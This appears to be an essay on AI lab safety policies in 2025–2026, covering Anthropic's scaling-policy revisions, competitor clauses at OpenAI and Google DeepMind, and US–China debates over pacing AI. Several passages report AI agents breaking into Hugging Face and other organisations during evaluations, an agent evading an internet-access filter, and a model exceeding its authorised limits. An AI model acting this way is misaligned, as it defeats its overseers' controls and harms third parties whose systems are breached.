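Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from May 2025 until February 2026, is a good example. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would test a model thoroughly after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. If the tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would act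 as though it had.

A model over the threshold needed a set of protections called ASL-3, which had to prevent persistent users from tricking the model into helping with weapons and most attackers from stealing its weights. If these protections were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

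Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and decided whether a model had passed. It could also rewrite the policy.

### The original pledge and its exceptions

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. In a footnote, it said it would not judge its models against those of other companies, because that could start a "race to the bottom". It added that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as one the company was adopting "unilaterally" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable feature.

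In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first.

By 2025 the exception was much broader. In a footnote to that year's policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. It argued that lowering them would then add only a little to the danger, which was the kind of reasoning it had rejected in 2023. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

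### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use, though none of its stated reasons concerned the Pentagon. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

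The two lists differ greatly for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, central records of its AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour and regular public reports on risk. It could keep all of these promises and still train a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Its 2025 policy required security against state-level thieves before a model could pass a similar threshold, although Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

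A duty to delay remains in an appendix on competitors, which applies only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there are signs that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the pace. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace even an entry-level researcher, though it found that possibility increasingly difficult to rule out (Anthropic).

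Anthropic must delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions before going further.

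Neither rule applies if even one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. People usually call this situation a dangerous race, and it is also when a promise to stop would hurt the company most. Anthropic will still try to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily wait until it has.

One criticism of Anthropic's paper on China is that it called for a large American lead without requiring anyone to use that lead for safety. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead partly addresses this, but the duty depends on Anthropic's lead over every competitor, not America's lead over China. If Chinese labs were two years behind and OpenAI two months behind, Anthropic would have no duty to delay under this rule.

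Anthropic later clarified that it could still pause when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require it. The appendix had no such statement when version 3.0 came out in February, but by July it included one that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too to make its models safer. Employees and critics can quote this statement, but the company still decides whether to pause.

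### Why Anthropic gave up the unconditional pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

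Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for future pressure from competitors rather than responding to a rival that had forced it to lower a safeguard.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, mentions another justification. Under the old rules, Anthropic had to take very expensive measures, or even pause, once it declared that a model had reached a higher threshold. That gave it a reason not to declare one, which could mislead the public about the risk. Any pledge that a company enforces against itself has this flaw. Anthropic could also have fixed it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, while keeping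 the pause requirement. Version 3.0 provides for outside reviewers, but they comment on Anthropic's risk reports and cannot stop a model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the loss of hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, and that moving to a conditional one was a "massive" change.

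The commenter is right about how Anthropic presented the policy in 2023, when it called its rules unilateral and rejected the excuse that others were worse. Karnofsky's point is stronger for 2025, when the footnote allowed the kind of exception he describes. But a company with an exception for extreme cases still has to justify using it, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic has to pause only if it can show that its competitors are far behind or careful.

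If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other developers are creating the same danger anyway, it must still report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use its competitors as an excuse without scrutiny.

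### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, that applies if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then change its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's (OpenAI). According to Fortune (2025), the clause was a main target of criticism when the revised framework came out.

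These conditions are stricter than the critics' summary suggests. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has released something, not because it fears that one will. But OpenAI decides whether the danger has changed and whether its own adjustment adds to that danger. The clause also treats a careless rival's release as a reason for OpenAI to relax its safety requirements, which reverses the idea behind the company's 2018 Charter that a careful rival's success was a reason to stop competing.

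Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, reasoning that they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Unlike OpenAI's condition, this one allowed the company to do less even if there had been no dangerous release.

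| Policy | Condition | Which competitor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Someone passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Any frontier developer | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead | Any competitor | Anthropic must delay until risk is contained or its lead ends |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Any competitor | Anthropic must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
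| OpenAI, 2025 | Someone releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Any frontier developer | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar rules | Any relevant developer | Google DeepMind may not adopt some safeguards |

Some duties do not depend on competitors. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models subject to the EU's AI Act, as well as its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. A careless rival might lead OpenAI to relax the commitments that go beyond the law, but the company would still have to follow European law.

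### Chinese rivals or commercial ones?

None of the clauses in the table is limited to foreign or Chinese developers. OpenAI could use its clause because of a release by DeepSeek, Google or Elon Musk's xAI, even though it had cited China to justify its requests to the White House only a month before the clause appeared. Anthropic's exceptions did not follow its public language. They referred to a rogue state in 2023, before Amodei published his essays on beating autocracies, and to "another actor" and "competitors" afterwards.

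A company mainly worried about China would probably have written different rules from Anthropic's. It might have promised to match the safeguards of other American labs except if China made a breakthrough, or to slow down whenever the United States was comfortably ahead. Anthropic made neither promise, and its policy mentions foreign states mostly as possible thieves of model weights. Even there, Anthropic turned security against the best state hackers into a recommendation for the industry and a research goal for itself, which is an odd choice if fear of China was driving the changes.

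Ordinary commercial competition is therefore the better explanation of the clauses. Customers can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an afternoon, and each company's nearest rival is usually another American one. This evidence is not conclusive, because a lawyer would use broad words like "another developer" whichever rival the company feared, and those words cover Chinese labs too. A Chinese lab could also matter a good deal under Anthropic's rule about careful competitors. If a Chinese lab with weak safeguards came close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic would no longer have to match its more careful competitors.

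Talk of a national race may also have weakened safety commitments indirectly. Officials who think every month counts are reluctant to pass rules that bind all developers, and without such rules a careful company has more reason to fear losing ground to less careful competitors. Anthropic gave the political climate as one reason for version 3.0, and had itself contributed to that climate by talking of American "dominance". This indirect effect is probably the most plausible link between geopolitical language and weaker commitments, but the evidence for it is Anthropic's own explanation of a decision that also suited it commercially. Anthropic's other two reasons would apply even without talk of competition with China.

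### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work that summer, while still talking about rivalry. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. There were also signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and they use it to train agents to work for long periods on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tightened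 the limits on what models could reach from inside its research systems. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 clause about competitors may be changed or removed.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

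OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

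These pauses are good evidence against the strong claim that developers who believe they are in a race cannot stop. OpenAI paused its largest training run even though it believed Chinese labs were only months behind, and it did so without requiring proof that those labs would stop too.

The August pauses are weaker evidence about the commitments. The companies were reacting to things their models had already done, whereas a safety policy is supposed to require action before anything goes wrong. The pauses lasted weeks, and both leading American labs had incidents that summer, so neither faced a rival that worked without interruption for long. A year-long pause, with a competitor about to release a better model, would be a much harder test. Anthropic also paused without the unconditional pledge it had dropped in February, so a company evidently doesn't need such a pledge to stop work that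 has become embarrassing or dangerous. A pledge matters more when the company has a lot to lose by stopping and the harm has not yet happened.

### Comparisons that might isolate the language

It is hard to know whether talk of a national race weakened these policies, because no one can compare the same company with and without such talk, and the available substitutes are poor. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy predates Amodei's essays on China, but by 2026 its models were far more capable, its business was much larger and Washington had changed its priorities, and any of these changes could explain version 3.0.

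Comparing companies also provides little evidence about whether talk of national rivalry affects safety. Chinese labs had a poor safety record until late 2026 despite talking less about beating a foreign rival, but they also work with less money, different laws and fewer chips. Among the American labs, Anthropic argues hardest for a lead over China and has written some of the most detailed safety rules, but its founders' worries about AI could explain both.

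Future risk reports may provide better evidence. Whenever Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors to justify a risky model, it has to explain how they affected its decision. If it names a Chinese lab's progress as a reason to go ahead, that would be much more direct evidence of a link between rivalry and safety than the wording of these policies.

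## The 2026 calls to slow down, and the answers from Washington and Beijing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work for a few weeks at a time. Over the same months, many of their leaders and employees began asking for the ability to slow down the whole industry. No company can do that alone, so they had to persuade governments. Some of these leaders and employees had spent years telling the same governments that America must stay ahead of China.

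### The letter from inside the labs

On 28 July employees of the leading American AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web reported on it (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

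The letter's signatories wanted a way to slow down if it became necessary, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

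The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the reason the labs turned to the government: a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also broke into another company, Modal Labs. Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

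Amodei had not softened his views on China. Days before the letter, other AI companies had signed a joint statement in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic instead published its own position, in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted by Willison). Amodei also called for a crackdown on distillation, and within days he signed an appeal for an international effort.

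### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In posts that millions of people read, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

Four days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

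Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were too weak to show researchers much about deception or loss of control, so nobody would have known what to do with the time. He believed that by 2026 models were strong enough to study, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

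He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

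The evaluators matter to the plan because a company will not slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating. The evaluators could solve that problem among American companies, but Amodei offered no equivalent for China beyond saying that governments must take the difficulty of verification seriously.

### Cooperating with China while holding it back

Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, the Chinese projects will overtake them unless China slows down too. This limit connects the American and Chinese parts of his plan.

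The American lead over China therefore limits how long US developers can slow down without being overtaken. That summer, national security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI had estimated the lead at six to nine months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. More time could come from China slowing down as well, or from the United States widening its lead. Amodei wanted both. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", and he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to protect models against theft and to act against distillation. He thought such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

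The United States combined the two during the Cold War, when it negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with Moscow while it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But the American and Soviet arsenals were comparable, and each side gave up something similar. Amodei was asking China to accept a slower pace and a growing disadvantage.

In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty as Beijing might see it. She asked what cooperation on frontier AI safety would look like if America wants China's help while restricting the computing power China needs to build frontier AI. Amodei would answer that Beijing has more reason to negotiate when it is behind, as Anthropic argued in its "2028" paper in May.

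Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the argument. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers, and that a country can lead on one capability while trailing on another. He also points out that when Amodei discusses safety, he expects AI systems to escape human control, yet when he discusses geopolitics, he treats them as obedient tools of the Chinese state.

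This second criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei does warn that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. Bauschard makes a better point about how Beijing would see a large American lead. He cites a 2025 report warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. The danger could therefore be greatest during the months that Amodei wants to spend on safety.

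### The answers to Amodei

Other company heads mostly supported him. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman said, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. A promise to slow down would have been harder to make, because slowing down depends on what competitors do.

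Trump answered on 14 September. According to WYSO, he called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Alberto also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump and Amodei agreed that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and Trump used that belief to justify rejecting the slowdown. Amodei's condition that companies slow down only as far as the American lead allowed was supposed to prevent this response. It evidently failed, perhaps because the condition is harder to repeat than "we must slow down." Trump did not get this language from Amodei, since his AI Action Plan had opened by describing a race for global dominance more than a year earlier.

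Beijing answered the same day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". The state-run *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said in the *Global Times* report carried by Sputnik that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting he needed China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap.

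*China Daily* accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

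In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser argued that nobody can expect China to negotiate after Amodei labelled it a "grave danger". But Chinese officials also had a material grievance, because Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, which they would have opposed however politely he asked. The replies to his essay are therefore not enough to separate the effect of hostile language from the effect of hostile policy.

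China's leaders also describe AI as a threat. The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could endanger the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He cited the power of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. His warning can be read as a reason for Beijing to build its own models faster, and also as a reason to talk to the United States, whose models it fears.

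### Share sales and elections

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and critics soon connected the two. Dave Karpf, who regularly analyzes technology executives' manifestos, pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading companies regulate themselves. In China, Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher who says he once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that technology companies have strong incentives to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is.

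A general slowdown could also help whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He needed to say this to attract other companies, but a critic would also expect the market leader to say it.

Coxon had already answered the charge in his resignation posts. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he said that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. Having just left, he had less reason than a current employee to promote the company, though he could speak only for the people he knew. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had called for regulation for years, even when people accused it of hype and of trying to capture the regulators. In November he added that the company had often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission.

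Outsiders cannot easily check how much revenue Anthropic gave up. The access it has since given to outside evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because evaluators may report things that hurt the share price. Investors are also unlikely to be reassured by hearing that the company's type of product might soon take over the internet, although some may conclude that anything so dangerous must be valuable. Anthropic could sincerely fear the technology and still benefit commercially from saying so.

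The suspicion that the warnings were aimed at the elections has less support. The letter and the essay came in the months before the November midterms, and Trump's use of the word "conspiracy" suggests he thought opponents were behind them. But the employees had asked Trump's administration to support the international effort. If it had agreed, Trump could have claimed some of the credit before the vote.

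### The September summit and the White House accord

Less than two weeks after Trump rejected the slowdown, he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington for three days. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they would use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" sounds fake to him.

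Trump said this did not mean slowing down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and he did not want to share much: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

On 29 September, three days after Xi went home, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It most closely matches the part of Amodei's plan on outside scrutiny. Trump would accept some form of inspectors, chosen without legislation, as long as nobody limited the speed of AI development.

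In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord and the incident channel. He now asked for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He ruled out stopping or pausing AI development altogether, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

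In a December response, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi was more concerned about rivalry among American companies. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push competitors to improve theirs, which he calls a race to the top, and he admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. But a company that leads to set an example also gives its competitors a leader to try to catch up with.

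### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains launched in December 2025. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

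The signatories declared that "economic security is fundamental to national security". They promised to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", in the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also planned working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on supply-chain cooperation. The coalition resembles the entente of democracies that Amodei described in 2024, but two of its signatories are Gulf monarchies. As in OpenAI for Countries, loyalty to an American supply chain seems to matter more than the form of government.

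When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department had said it did not mean to isolate any country. But Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The next day, Washington issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

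Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident mechanism discussed in September was not yet operational and that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

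The results were more general. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents want people involved in every military decision made with AI, and that neither wants AI to carry out major military actions on its own. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

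Bessent's version is more specific, and it goes further than the November 2024 agreement in which Washington and Beijing said they would not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. It is also close to one of the two limits for which the administration blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. But a statement by two presidents about major military actions leaves the Pentagon more freedom than a contract clause would, and neither government has said how the other could verify compliance.

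By the end of the summit, the two governments had promised to talk about incidents and to keep people in charge of weapons, but neither had agreed to slow down. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce ran until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why talks opened while pacing failed

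The talks had origins other than the calls from the employees and Amodei. AI had been on the agenda of the May summit in Beijing, largely because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The nuclear agreement dated from 2024. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes Treasury talks with Beijing that were already covering financial stability and the misuse of AI by malign actors. The Hugging Face attack would have worried both governments regardless of what Amodei wrote about it.

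Trade also mattered. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told *The Straits Times* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that Trump is Xi's best option. This partly supports Amodei's view that pressure brings Beijing into talks. But Beijing came mainly to get the pressure reduced, a step Amodei opposes, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week.

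Trump had reasons besides China for refusing to slow down. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office and has backed the industry against state regulation ever since. He dislikes regulation and wants data centres built, so he would probably have rejected a slowdown even without a foreign rival, though he would have needed a different argument.

The two outcomes are easier to reconcile given what each would have required countries to give up. A channel for reporting incidents does not require any country to give up its lead, and rivals need one more than friends do. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, months after nearly going to war over Cuba. Pacing requires a country to slow down and trust that its rival is doing the same. Talk of rivalry makes it much harder to win support for pacing, and Amodei's essay did not overcome that difficulty. The official dialogue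 went ahead despite his hostile words, but it did not take up his main request.

### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, thinks Amodei's rule is flawed because nobody can say when the lead is large enough. In a December 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, she describes a trip to Washington where several people told her America needed stricter export controls to get far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead that required, no one had a clear answer, and she concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei himself wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

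Qian argues that tests of general capability have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or winning. She calls their reasons the "but China" bundle, and a person who loses the argument about benchmarks can always switch to another reason in it. The reasons cover what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and what comes out of it (commercial products, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

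She thinks most of the items are misleading or do not affect who leads at the frontier:

- **Talent.** People point to famous researchers who have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is little use for frontier training without advanced chips.
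- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so both countries train largely on the same internet. Improvements also depend increasingly on post-training, the specialised training that follows. One estimate puts its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute at about 5 per cent in early 2024 and 55 per cent by late 2026.

Qian argues that people who fear losing to China look for evidence that supports the fear, mistaking Beijing's ambitions for achievements and assuming single examples are typical. She warns that unless someone addresses this anxiety, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

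Trump's remarks in September support Qian's argument better than her conversations in Washington do. He put the lead at a year or more, which is within the 12–24 months that Anthropic had asked for, and treated it as a reason to keep going. Qian is less convincing when she treats the demand for a larger lead as mostly anxiety. Estimates of the lead range from six months to two years, and DeepSeek surprised many experts in January 2025, so a cautious official could reasonably want a margin for error.

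Amodei's rule also differs from "get ahead first" in that it sets no minimum lead before companies may slow down. They can use whatever lead they have, so a six-month lead would allow some slowing immediately. But officials who always want a larger lead may never agree to give up any of it.

The best reply to that difficulty is to estimate how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it would lose less than most people assume, because Chinese labs benefit from following American ones closely and would get less help if American labs slowed down. The article calls this "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind without drafting. Chinese labs draft by distilling American models, but also by reusing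 methods that American labs have shown to work, buying similar training data and, in some cases, stealing secrets.

Suppose drafting gives China about six months of progress, and American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months to test it. Chinese labs would then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The article is less optimistic about limits on compute or on automated research, which would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a lab back less than one might expect. If each step takes ten times as much, for example, giving up half sets the lab back by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step.

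If this is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without waiting for an enormous lead or an agreement with Beijing. The argument depends on an uncertain estimate of how much China drafts, and it assumes that Chinese labs won't find a better route of their own once they have less to copy. It is most convincing for release delays, but the article itself says these are not really pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the labs. The Hugging Face attack took place during one of OpenAI's evaluations, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented it.

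## Models and experiments: does hostile framing make racers less safe?

Some of Amodei's critics say that the way he talks about China makes both sides race harder, but the effect of hostile words cannot be separated from that of hostile policies in the events of 2026. Models and experiments can vary one factor and hold the others constant, although their contests are far simpler than the real one.

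### How a lead and enmity affect safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later papers start from. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

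A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
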